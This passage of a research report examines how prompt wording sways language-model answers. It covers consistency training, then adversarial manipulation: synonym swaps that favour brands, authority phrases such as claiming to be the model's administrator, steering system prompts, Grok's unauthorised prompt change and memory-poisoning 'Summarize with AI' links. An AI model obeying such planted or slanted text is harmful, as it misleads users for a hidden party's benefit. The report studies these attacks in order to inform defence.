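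$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{reworded}}+\lambda_3\,\text{JS}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The $\lambda$ values are weights that the researchers choose. The first two terms are the usual losses for the two wordings. The third is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answer probabilities $p$ and $q$ that they produce:

$$\text{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

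If one wording gives the Alder 80% and the Birch 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.024. If the second wording gives them 20% and 80% instead, the divergence is 0.193. It is zero whenever the two wordings produce the same probabilities, even if both favour the wrong laptop.

That may be why the penalty did little by itself. Paraphrasing the commands reduced LLaMA 7B's accuracy at identifying intents by 8.6% in relative terms. Adding only the Jensen-Shannon penalty recovered 9% of that loss. Across all types of rewording and both parts of the task, it recovered between 5% and 19%. Training on about 6,000 paraphrased commands with their correct answers recovered 31%, and adding the penalty to that training recovered 57%. Training on about 50,000 reworded commands without the penalty also recovered 57%, so on this task the penalty mainly reduced the number of examples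 needed.

### Aligning internal states

Before it produces each token, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, tried to make this state similar for different wordings of one task. Their method, CoIN, compares an example's hidden state $h$ with two kinds of others. The state $h^+$ comes from the same question with a paraphrased instruction. The states $h^-_j$ come from the same instruction with other questions, which have different answers. The added loss is

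$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as the states of the paraphrased pair get closer together and those of the other questions move away.

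Yan and colleagues compared CoIN with ordinary fine-tuning of the model Alpaca on the same data. CoIN's average accuracy on ten language tests was 1.5 percentage points higher with paraphrased instructions and 4.4 points higher when software had replaced words in the instructions. The model had trained on the tasks but had not seen these instructions.

### Training against the worst paraphrase

Average accuracy can improve while a few wordings still fail badly. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, observed that the paraphrases with the worst answers tended to produce hidden states further from that of the original request, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, therefore disturbs the hidden state directly instead of searching for a bad paraphrase:

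1. With the weights fixed, find the largest disturbance that changes the loss on the correct answer by no more than a small amount. This limit is meant to preserve the request's meaning.
2. With the disturbance fixed, adjust the weights so that the model produces the correct answer despite it.

The new method was tested on 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. A judge model estimated how often each answer beat GPT-4's answer to the original request, and the worst-case score used the least successful wording of each request. For Llama 3 8B, this score rose from 1.44% with ordinary fine-tuning to 1.99% with the new method, while a simpler consistency penalty reached 3.09%. The new method scored 4.98% on the same model and benchmark in another of the paper's experiments, so a gain of half a point is too small to mean much. The best-case score was 49.79%, so the answers still varied widely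 between wordings.

### Differences between templates and between questions

The papers on these methods used different models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. Sadrieh tested most of the methods under the same conditions, using human-written templates, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 datasets of other tasks. The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B, none of which had been instruction-tuned.

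The thesis separates two ways in which wording can matter. One template may be worse than another on nearly every question, or the two may fail on different questions. To measure this, Sadrieh compares two gaps:

$$\text{interaction}=1-\frac{\text{gap between the best and worst templates' average scores}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst scores on each question}}$$

In the earlier example with three templates, each template was right for three of the four customers, so the top gap is 0. For three customers, one template was right and another was wrong, so the bottom gap is 0.75 and the interaction is 100%. If one template were best for every customer and another were worst for every customer, the interaction would be 0%.

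The 54% mentioned earlier is this measure averaged across the four models, so it is a share of the best-to-worst gap rather than of the variance. The interaction's share ranged from 15% on HellaSwag, where some templates did badly on almost every question, to more than 70% on ANLI and WiC. A high share doesn't mean that each template suits a recognisable kind of question, because answers that flip when two options are nearly tied also count as interaction.

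### Merging conflicting gradients

During training, the gradient determines the direction and size of the change to each trainable parameter. Different templates for the same questions produce different gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates produced gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the trainable parameters. The figure was 64% in Llama 3.1 8B. Sadrieh did not measure this in the Qwen models.

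These figures overstate the disagreement, because a parameter counts as conflicting if even one template's gradient has the opposite sign, however small that gradient is. With five templates and random signs, 94% of the parameters would count as conflicting. The gradients mostly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, but averaging them still reduced their size by about a fifth in the smaller model.

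Prompt-TIES tries to avoid this loss:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each template on the same questions.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
4. Average only the entries with that sign.

If three templates change a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.33 and Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. Prompt-DARE differs in the second step, where it removes a random 20% of the entries and scales up the rest to compensate.

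The table gives each method's average score on the new tasks (the overlap between generated and correct answers, out of 100), followed by the variance across templates. For a question scored only as right or wrong, the variance is 0 if all templates agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The average leaves out questions on which every template did badly.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
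|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template (the first in each dataset) | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Several templates, one at a time (as in PAFT) | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
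| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

On the two small models, the merging methods reduced the variance by 41% to 55% compared with shuffling. Prompt-TIES scored 2.2 points lower than shuffling on Llama and 0.7 points lower on Qwen, and Prompt-DARE 4.1 and 0.8 points lower. (The thesis's text calls the merging methods the most accurate on Qwen3 0.6B, but its results table puts shuffling first.)

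The near-halving depends a good deal on how the answers are scored. If the average includes only questions that the model answered exactly right with at least one template, Prompt-TIES reduces the variance by 21% on the small Llama model and 40% on the small Qwen model. When Sadrieh instead checked which answer in a list the models gave the highest probability, the reductions were only 8% and 2%. Sadrieh argues that this method hides instability that users would notice, which is reasonable for an assistant that writes its own text. But the small reductions also suggest that merging mostly stabilised what the models wrote and had little effect on which listed answer was most probable.

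Some of the added consistency was in wrong answers. In one test item, a couple got engaged and the model must give the more likely result. After training with Prompt-TIES, the small Llama model answered under all seven templates that the couple took some time apart. Under three of the seven templates, the shuffled model had correctly answered that they planned a wedding.

The advantage of merging largely disappeared on the 8B models. Sadrieh fully fine-tuned the small models but used LoRA on the large ones, a technique that needs less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA's parameters are unsuited to being merged one by one. That is plausible, but the large models differed from the small ones in both size and training technique, so either could explain the result.

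For most purposes, shuffling several templates is probably the better choice. It scored highest on three of the four models and doesn't need a separate gradient for each template. Picking one good template for training is a poor substitute, because the best template for Llama 3.2 1B was also the best for Qwen3 0.6B on only about 30% of the datasets.

### Why the penalties did not carry over

PPCL and CoIN worked in their original tests, which used new wordings of familiar tasks. Sadrieh also tested them on unfamiliar tasks and measured what each method's penalty changed.

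PPCL taught the small Llama model to treat particular templates as equivalent. With those templates and new questions, its Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.024, compared with 0.032 for the shuffled model. With new tasks and templates, the PPCL model no longer had the lower divergence, at 0.088 compared with 0.084. PPCL had the lowest variance of any method on Llama 3.1 8B but the highest on both Qwen models.

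CoIN measured similarity in the wrong place. It compares hidden states at the last token of the correct answer, which the model is given during training. Because the contrasting questions always have different answers, a model can reduce the loss just by representing that answer. At that token, the small Llama model trained with CoIN had a cosine similarity 0.78 higher for rewordings of one question than for different questions, while the gap for the shuffled model was 0.02. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, the gap was 0.21 for CoIN and 0.24 for the shuffled model. A model in use never receives the correct answer in advance, so only the state at the end of the prompt could help it.

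Sadrieh then moved CoIN's comparison to the end of the prompt. The difference there rose to 0.61 on both small models, but their answers did not become steadier, and Qwen's score fell by 4.4 points. Similar hidden states for similar prompts may accompany robustness without causing it.

### Whether a model can become too consistent

Training for consistency might teach a model to overlook a small change that matters, such as "under 500 euros" instead of "under 900 euros".

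In one example from PPCL, the software paraphrased "create an alarm for today at ten am" as "set a reminder for today at ten am". Before the consistency training, the model filed the reminder under the calendar, which is arguably correct. Afterwards it set an alarm, which Qiang and colleagues count as a successful repair. The fault lies in the training pair, which had passed an automatic similarity check.

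They also trained the model to ignore sound-alike errors, so that it reads "give mi moore lite" as a request for more light rather than a message about a person called Moore. That makes sense for a smart speaker that mishears people, but it could be a mistake in an application where users type names.

Some evidence suggests that CoIN doesn't make models less sensitive to wording in general. It raised accuracy by 5.4 points on tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing and by 6.3 points on judging grammar. A model that had stopped noticing small differences in wording should have got worse at both. However, these tests vary the text the model examines rather than the instruction. CoIN's contrasting examples all share one instruction, so they don't teach the model to notice when the instruction changes.

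A better test would measure both whether a model ignores harmless rewording and whether it responds to changes in meaning. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It records how much the score changes when a paraphrase replaces the caption, and how often the score falls when the new caption gets an object, colour or number wrong. A model that gave every caption the same score would be perfect on the first measure and fail the second. A shop could build a similar test by pairing each harmless rewording of a request with an edit that should change the recommendation.

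Details about the user can matter too. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent, but argues that answers should stay the same across users' backgrounds only when the background is irrelevant to the task. For example, an assistant recommending a laptop should consider that a customer works as a video editor but ignore their nationality.

### Ordinary rewording and deliberate attacks

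These results provide little evidence about how models handle prompts deliberately worded to make them fail. PAFT's test prompts came from language models asked for sensible prompts, and Wei and colleagues leave malicious ones to future work. Sadrieh used human-written templates without typing errors. PPCL's rewordings were random synonyms, sound-alikes and automatic paraphrases. Latent adversarial paraphrasing uses an adversary only during training, and Fu and Barez tested it on ordinary paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. For CoIN, Yan and colleagues generated some edits with attack software, but they don't report running it against the model they had trained.

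The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose 1% of rewordings change the assistant's recommendation. A customer has a 1% chance of using one by accident. An attacker who tests 300 rewordings, picked independently at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The training methods reword only the template or the user's request. A merchant would instead edit the product description, which the assistant is supposed to take into account.

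## Rewording a prompt to favour a chosen answer

A merchant who writes a product description controls only that part of the prompt, but someone who supplies the customer's question can do more. Chatbots suggest questions to click on, websites collect ready-made prompts, and browser extensions offer to improve what a user has typed. If the Alder's manufacturer paid one of these services, it could look for a wording of "Which laptop should I buy?" that makes assistants name the Alder more often, and customers would then send that wording themselves.

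### What counts as manipulation

Adversarial prompt manipulation has to be deliberate, and its purpose is to serve the manipulator and not the user. The text that somebody chooses or changes doesn't have to be false or strange, and it doesn't have to contain an instruction. Four related things are easy to confuse with it:

| What happens | Example | How it relates to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental sensitivity | A developer changes "recommend" to "choose", and the Alder gains | Nobody picked the wording for that effect |
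| Open instruction | A customer asks for reasons to buy an Alder | The user wrote the instruction and wants the result |
| Prompt injection | A product page tells the assistant to recommend the Alder | This is one method of manipulation, which works only if the model obeys text it should treat as data |
| Defeating safety training | A user disguises a request that the model should refuse | The user is usually the one doing it, and the developer's rules are the target |

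The definition is harder to apply when the person who writes the text has some right to influence the answer, as when a brand pays a prompt library. Customers can discount a prompt that the library labels as an advertisement, as they would any other advertisement. But if the library chooses adjectives to favour the brand and presents the prompt as neutral, that is manipulation, even though every word fits the customer's question.

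Amazon already connects suggested questions with advertising. Its Sponsored Products and Sponsored Brands prompts draw on product pages and campaign data, and clicking one may open a conversation with its shopping assistant, Rufus. This is ordinary advertising if shoppers can tell who paid for the question, but it would become manipulation if an advertiser could choose the wording for an effect that shoppers can't see.

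An operator's system prompt is another difficult case. People expect a shop to promote its own stock, so telling the assistant to mention the house brand first is much like putting it in the shop window. Telling the assistant to describe the Alder's seven-hour battery as "all-day" would be manipulation, because it works against what the customer asked for. Customers can seldom check which kind of instruction the assistant has been given. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not disclose the system prompts of their most advanced systems, nor did Meta and DeepSeek for the services they ran themselves.

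A user who asks "Isn't the Alder the best laptop?" may also get a slanted answer. The user chose those words, so this isn't adversarial, but it would be if a paid prompt provider had suggested the question.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, measured how much questions of this kind can slant an answer. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half also told the model to focus on evidence for the belief or on evidence against it. Every prompt had a counterpart that favoured the opposite answer, so a model unaffected by the wording would give the favoured answer half the time.

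| Model | Followed the instruction | Went against it | Agreed with the stated belief | Disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 14.0% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 17.5% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 25.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 27.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 32.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 39.7% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

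The gap between the first two columns estimates the share of answers that the instruction determined, which is about 70% for Gemini and 19% for Claude. The stated belief determined far fewer, at most 13%. Adas and colleagues found no significant effect of the belief on Gemini, but they counted its noncommittal answers as disagreement with the user. Of Gemini's yes-or-no answers, 54% agreed with the user.

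Adas and colleagues call the effect of the instruction "manipulation". Under this report's definition it is an open instruction, and a model that supplies one-sided evidence on request is partly working as intended. Following the instruction is harder to justify on questions of fact. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the models followed the instruction in 75% of their answers, and some justified a "no" by bringing in curved surfaces. More reasoning effort made no systematic difference.

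### Choosing among synonyms

A prompt that asks for one-sided evidence is obviously biased. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts whose bias users wouldn't notice. In their threat model, an untrusted prompt provider wants models to mention a target, such as a brand or a political party, more often. The provider can suggest prompts and test them beforehand, but can't change the model's weights or system prompt. Neither the prompt nor the answer may make the user suspicious.

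Lin and colleagues started with 524 base prompts drafted by ChatGPT, which they had checked. Of these, 449 asked for recommendations in 77 product categories, and 75 asked about 11 societal topics, such as which country won the space race. They then swapped words in each prompt for near-synonyms. Existing dictionaries contained some poor substitutes, such as "raw" for "newest", so they compiled their own lists, with 94 words for products and 38 for societal topics.

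Even these short lists produced 6,144 versions of one prompt. Generating answers to all of them would have taken too long, so the researchers scored each version $x$ by how likely the model was to begin its answer with one of a set of target words $T$:

$$\ell(x)=-\ln P(\text{answer begins with a word in }T\mid x)$$

For Apple laptops, $T$ might contain "Apple" and "MacBook". The version with the lowest score gives these words the highest probability. Lin and colleagues selected that version, collected 1,000 answers to it and 1,000 to the base prompt, and counted how many mentioned the target in the first 64 tokens.

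The score requires token probabilities, so the researchers used six small open models: Llama 2 7B, two versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. A provider without access to probabilities could test versions of a prompt by sampling answers, but this would cost much more.

### The typical gain and the largest one

The largest gain from swapping synonyms was 78.3 percentage points. The average gain was between 0.43 and 2.05 points for brands, depending on the model, and between 0.26 and 1.68 points for societal topics. These averages cover only targets that appeared in 0.1% to 50% of answers to the base prompt.

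For every 1,000 customers who use an altered prompt, an average brand gains between 4 and 21 mentions. The largest gain, 783 mentions, came from one of more than 13,000 combinations of prompt, target and model. A provider that can choose which brand and question to sell can look for cases like that, but a manufacturer that wants to promote one laptop has far fewer combinations to choose from.

The researchers also compared whole paraphrases, which produced much larger differences. In one pair of questions about pressure cookers, Gemma never mentioned the brand Instant Pot in response to one question and always mentioned it in response to the other. But one question asked for durability and convenience, and the other asked for precise controls and possibly a digital display, so a human adviser might also have recommended different cookers. The synonyms are therefore the better test of wording,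 though they aren't perfect. One altered prompt replaced "diverse" with "dissimilar", which changes the meaning slightly and sounds odd.

Lin and colleagues argue that even the average gain could justify the cost. An online advertisement cost about $0.004 to $0.01 per showing at the time, and they estimate that selecting an altered prompt costs between $0.00006 and $0.012. But that estimate covers a single call to the model, and their method scores every version of the prompt. At the same prices, scoring the prompt with 6,144 versions would cost up to $0.37 on the cheapest model they considered and up to $74 on the most expensive.

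If an extra mention is worth $0.004, the provider needs 93 of them to recover $0.37. At an average gain of 0.43 percentage points, that takes about 21,500 uses of the prompt. A large shopping site could reach that number easily, but most pages in a prompt library probably couldn't.

### Why a push matters most near a tie

A low average gain doesn't necessarily mean that the wording had a weak effect. Suppose a change of wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the Alder:

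| Chance of the Alder before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 points |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 points |

The same push gains almost ten times as much from an even chance as from 2%. For a small push $\delta$, the gain is roughly

$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$. Most brands are rarely a model's first choice, so a fairly strong push on each of them would still produce a low average. Reporting the change in log-odds for each prompt would separate weak pushes from unlikely brands.

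Near-ties can't explain the largest gain, though. The smallest push that could add 78.3 points would take a brand from 10.9% to 89.2%, a change of 4.2 in log-odds. That is equivalent to evidence of about 67 to 1 in the brand's favour. In that case, a few synonyms reversed a clear preference. (Log-odds are only a summary here, because a brand can come up at any of several places in an answer.)

The Alder's manufacturer would find it easiest to change the shop assistant's answer in the Alder's favour on questions for which the Alder is already a close second. The assistant's developer should watch the same questions.

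### What people noticed

Lin and colleagues ran an online study with 845 participants in the United States to test whether altered prompts influence people. Participants imagined that they were shopping for a product and that a chatbot had suggested a question. Each read one prompt, either base or altered, followed by one answer. They rated the prompt and the answer for qualities such as clarity, then said which brands the answer recommended and which they would pick.

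| Product and model | Would pick the target brand, base → altered | Listed it among the recommendations, base → altered |
|---|---|---|
| TV (Gemma) | 25.0% → 57.1% | 33.8% → 80.0% |
| Internet provider (Gemma) | 23.9% → 39.1% | 46.2% → 78.2% |
| Parcel delivery (Gemma) | 10.6% → 41.4% | 22.7% → 58.6% |
| Games console (Llama 3) | 0.0% → 11.2% | 18.3% → 64.8% |
| Investment platform (Llama 3) | 14.1% → 40.3% | 38.0% → 58.4% |
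| Laptop (Llama 3) | 5.3% → 7.1% | 61.3% → 74.3% |

Neither difference for laptops was statistically significant, nor was the difference in picks for internet providers. In the other cases, the altered prompts influenced what people noticed or chose.

The altered prompts also aroused little suspicion. Participants judged the prompts and answers in the base and altered versions as statistically equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons. Of the other six, three favoured the altered version, two were inconclusive, and one favoured the base version because participants found the altered games console prompt less clear. No participant saw both versions of a prompt, but a customer who clicks on a suggested question wouldn't either.

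The study doesn't show how a typical altered prompt would affect shoppers. Lin and colleagues picked the pairs of prompts with the largest gains among product categories that people cared about and might discuss with a chatbot. The share of participants who would pick the target rose by an average of 19.5 points across the six products, while the average altered prompt raised mentions by about 2 points at most. The purchases were also imaginary, and someone about to spend 900 euros on a laptop would probably read more than one answer. The study is therefore good evidence that an unusually effective prompt can escape notice, but much weaker evidence of how often a provider could find one for a given brand.

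### Do the words work by association?

Lin and colleagues suggest that some synonyms work because they often appeared near the target in the training text. For example, the models almost always recommended Netflix when a prompt about streaming services contained the word "reliable", and online articles often call Netflix reliable. If this explanation is right, "reliable" affects the answer much as "50 metres" does in the car wash question.

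The evidence that words favour a brand because of their association with it is weak. The researchers cite a few web pages that connect Netflix with reliability, but they did not count how often the words appeared together in the models' training text. They also could not identify an associated word in every prompt that worked well. Swapping more words did not always increase the largest gain. This is consistent with a few words causing most of the effect, but it doesn't show that association is the reason. A better test would put the same word into many different questions and check whether it favours the same brand each time.

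If associations in widely read text are the cause, an altered prompt should often work on several models, because their training texts overlap. Lin and colleagues took the most successful prompts from four of the open models and tried them on two closed ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. For most pairs of models, the gains were weakly correlated (below 0.4). The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, with a correlation of 0.86.

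These correlations are hard to interpret because they use relative gains, which depend heavily on the starting point. Two examples from the paper's appendix, each of which changed a single adjective, show the problem:

| Question and target | Model | Before | After | Relative gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations, Shell | Gemma | 10.3% | 57.4% | 457% | 2.46 |
| Petrol stations, Shell | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.7% | 90.1% | 116% | 2.54 |
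| Investment platforms, Fidelity | Llama 3 | 48.9% | 79.3% | 62% | 1.39 |
| Investment platforms, Fidelity | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 56.7% | 159% | 1.54 |

The change of adjective had very different effects on the two models in each example when measured by relative gain, but almost equal effects when measured in log-odds. The correlations may therefore understate how well the prompts transfer. But the researchers picked these examples because they worked, so the examples can't show how common such transfer is. The tests show that altered prompts can carry over to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is several generations old, so they don't show whether this still happens with current models.

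### Phrases that make an instruction seem important

Some learned tendencies seem to be common to many models. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), a study of short phrases such as "This is urgent", gave five open models two conflicting instructions. One might ask for a paragraph arguing that remote work improves productivity, and the other for one arguing that it reduces productivity. Both were in the same message, with nothing to show which mattered more, and the models tried to follow both between 75% and 97% of the time.

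The researchers then put one of 400 phrases, averaging eight words, in front of the second instruction. The phrases represented 13 strategies, including claims of authority, appeals to guilt and fictional role-play. With a phrase in place, the two Qwen models followed only the second instruction 60% and 64% of the time, the two Mistral models 27% and 44%, and Kimi-K2 40%.

Part of this effect comes from inserting any text at all. Nonsense words in the same place led the Qwen models to follow only the second instruction 42% of the time. Compared with nonsense words, meaningful phrases raised the rate by 43% to 233% in relative terms, depending on the model. In preliminary tests, phrases in front of the first instruction affected the answers much less, so the researchers tested only phrases in front of the second.

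The strategies ranked similarly across the five models. Reminding the model of a past favour, claiming to be its administrator and giving a blunt order worked best, while claims that other AI systems had complied and hypothetical framings worked worst. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.84 on Kendall's measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The ten most effective phrases led models to follow only the second instruction 74% to 85% of the time, and the ten least effective did so less than 11% of the time.

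Someone who wanted to steer an unfamiliar model could use this ranking to decide what to try first. But most of these phrases would look strange in a question that a shop suggested to its customers, because customers don't usually claim to administer the assistant. They would be more useful in text that the customer never reads. The phrases help one instruction take priority over another, but Geng and colleagues did not test whether they make a model prefer one product when the prompt doesn't tell it to.

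### Steering with unrelated text

Both the word-association account and the ranking of phrases suggest that an attacker exploits tendencies a person could understand. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far prompts with no obvious connection to the questions can steer a model's answers. The researchers had a language model write system prompts that described a persona, a ritual or a style of speech, and discarded any that used words related to the test questions. They then ran three rounds of automatic prompt search that aimed for a chosen result instead of only for correct answers. The search needed only the target model's answers, not its weights or probabilities.

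One goal was to make models choose option A whatever the question. The table compares the best unrelated prompts with a direct command to pick the first answer, by the share of answers that were A:

| Model | GPQA, command / unrelated | OpenBookQA, command / unrelated | MMLU-Pro, command / unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 92.2% / 99.7% | 89.9% / 99.9% | 89.0% / 99.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.1% / 69.7% | 24.4% / 73.7% | 35.9% / 58.0% |
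| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.3% / 63.9% | 35.2% / 81.5% | 51.5% / 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 51.1% / 68.2% | 83.0% / 82.8% | 28.4% / 59.0% |

The unrelated prompts did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest model, which answers about 95% of OpenBookQA questions correctly with ordinary prompts, switched away from the correct answer almost every time that answer wasn't A.

The results for other goals are weaker than they look. With unrelated prompts, the smallest model answered 81% of GPQA questions wrongly, but it already got 63% to 73% of them wrong with ordinary prompts. On school maths problems, prompts meant to produce prime numbers did so in 14.4% to 15.4% of answers on all four models. Because the figures vary so little between very different models, they probably reflect how many of the problems have prime answers, in which case the prompts had almost no effect. A direct command raised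 the largest model's share of prime answers to 66%. The clearest case of steering towards wrong answers was on OpenBookQA, where an unrelated prompt made the largest model answer wrongly 81% of the time.

The prompts for option A were also more closely related to that answer than the name suggests, because Batorski and colleagues had the language model write about primacy, or coming first. They checked that their prompts had little in common with descriptions of the test questions, but a text about coming first can be closely related to choosing the first option even if it is unrelated to physics.

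One experiment used prompts made mostly of meaningless characters, with just enough English to set the answer format. These prompts raised accuracy about as much as readable prompts did, but were much less effective at getting models to answer A. On GPQA, the largest model answered A 99.7% of the time with a readable prompt and 56.7% of the time with a gibberish one. The format instructions may therefore explain much of the gain in accuracy, while steering models towards a particular answer depended on the meaning of the text.

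The prompts that raised accuracy transferred poorly. One that the search had found for OLMo on school maths scored 89.7% with OLMo but only 37.8% with the smallest Qwen model, compared with 53.2% for a prompt found for Qwen. A prompt that OLMo had used for medical questions reduced Qwen's accuracy on maths to 0.1%, probably because it made the model answer with a letter instead of a number. Batorski and colleagues conclude that such prompts exploit quirks of a particular model and test. That may be less true of the option A prompts, whose theme gives different models the same hint, but the transfer results don't include them.

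These findings weaken the idea that attackers exploit understandable priors, but don't overturn it. An attacker doesn't need to know why a text works, because a program can find one by trial and error. Knowing a model's tendencies still helps an attacker choose where to start the search, as the theme of coming first did here, and judge which kinds of phrase are likely to work on a model they can't test. In the shop example, a prompt that doesn't mention the Alder and has no obvious connection to laptops could still favour the Alder. But using the method as Batorski and colleagues tested it requires control of the system prompt, and anyone with that control can simply instruct the model to favour the Alder.

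### Altered and planted prompts in real services

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that somebody had got around its review process on May 14 and changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

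The change fits the definition because it was deliberate and made Grok push a political message that users had not asked about. xAI did not say who was responsible or why they did it. People noticed because Grok raised the subject in conversations about other things. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

xAI promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and public system prompts, and xAI has since published prompts for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication helps only if the published text matches what the model receives. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the team's explanation that a code update had "undesirably altered" its behaviour. On that account, it was an accident and not manipulation. But Willison noticed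 that a line the team blamed, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

Outsiders can also plant text in other people's prompts. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages and emails with links labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a message already written, which contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company behind the link as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about their users and add them to later conversations, so a saved note could bias recommendations toward the company weeks after the user has forgotten the link.

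Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind among AI-related links in email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools for making such links are available, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

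Microsoft classifies these links as prompt injection. Injected instructions usually come from a web page that the assistant is reading, but here the instruction arrives in the user's own message. Under a ranking of instructions by source, such as OpenAI's, the model would give it the same authority as any other instruction from the user. The user clicked the link but asked only for a summary, so this is still manipulation.

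The report shows that companies are trying this, but not how often it works. Microsoft says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier.

The person who changed Grok's prompt and the companies that planted these links all used explicit instructions, which anyone who saw the text could recognise. Swapping one adjective for another in a prompt library would leave no such trace, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

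## Writing product and tool descriptions that models prefer

The Birch's manufacturer writes the product description, so it doesn't need access to the customer's question or the shop's system prompt. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is marketers' term for editing one's own content so that AI systems show or recommend it more often.

Retrieval software first picks the descriptions that most closely match a customer's request, often by comparing lists of numbers that represent the request and each description. The model then compares the descriptions it receives. A description can do well in one step and badly in the other, as *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found in a small test with ten skincare products. The description of the only famous brand matched the request poorly. When the software sent the model five products, that brand was never among them, so the model never recommended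 it. When the software sent all ten, the model recommended it every time. Adding a claim of clinical evidence to a rival's description hardly improved its match with the request, but with that claim added and all ten products in the prompt, the model chose the rival in 81% of trials.

A claim like this contains no instruction that the model could ignore. The model needs facts from the description to do its job and usually can't check them, so a 16-hour battery life counts in the Birch's favour whether or not the figure is true.

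### A famous name among identical products

Chu and Hou tested how much evidence an unknown brand needs to beat a famous one. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. They did the same in a smaller test with USB cables from Anker and batteries from Duracell.

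When only two products competed, the real brand won 96.6% of trials when both had good specifications and 3.0% when only the invented brand had them. This difference in specifications lowered the log-odds of the real brand winning from 3.3 to −3.5, a shift of almost 7.

However, the real brand won only 95.8% of trials when it also had the better specifications. If the effects of the name and the specifications were additive, it should have won nearly all of them. The 4% it lost probably reflects something else, such as list position, in which case the true lean may be larger than 3.3.

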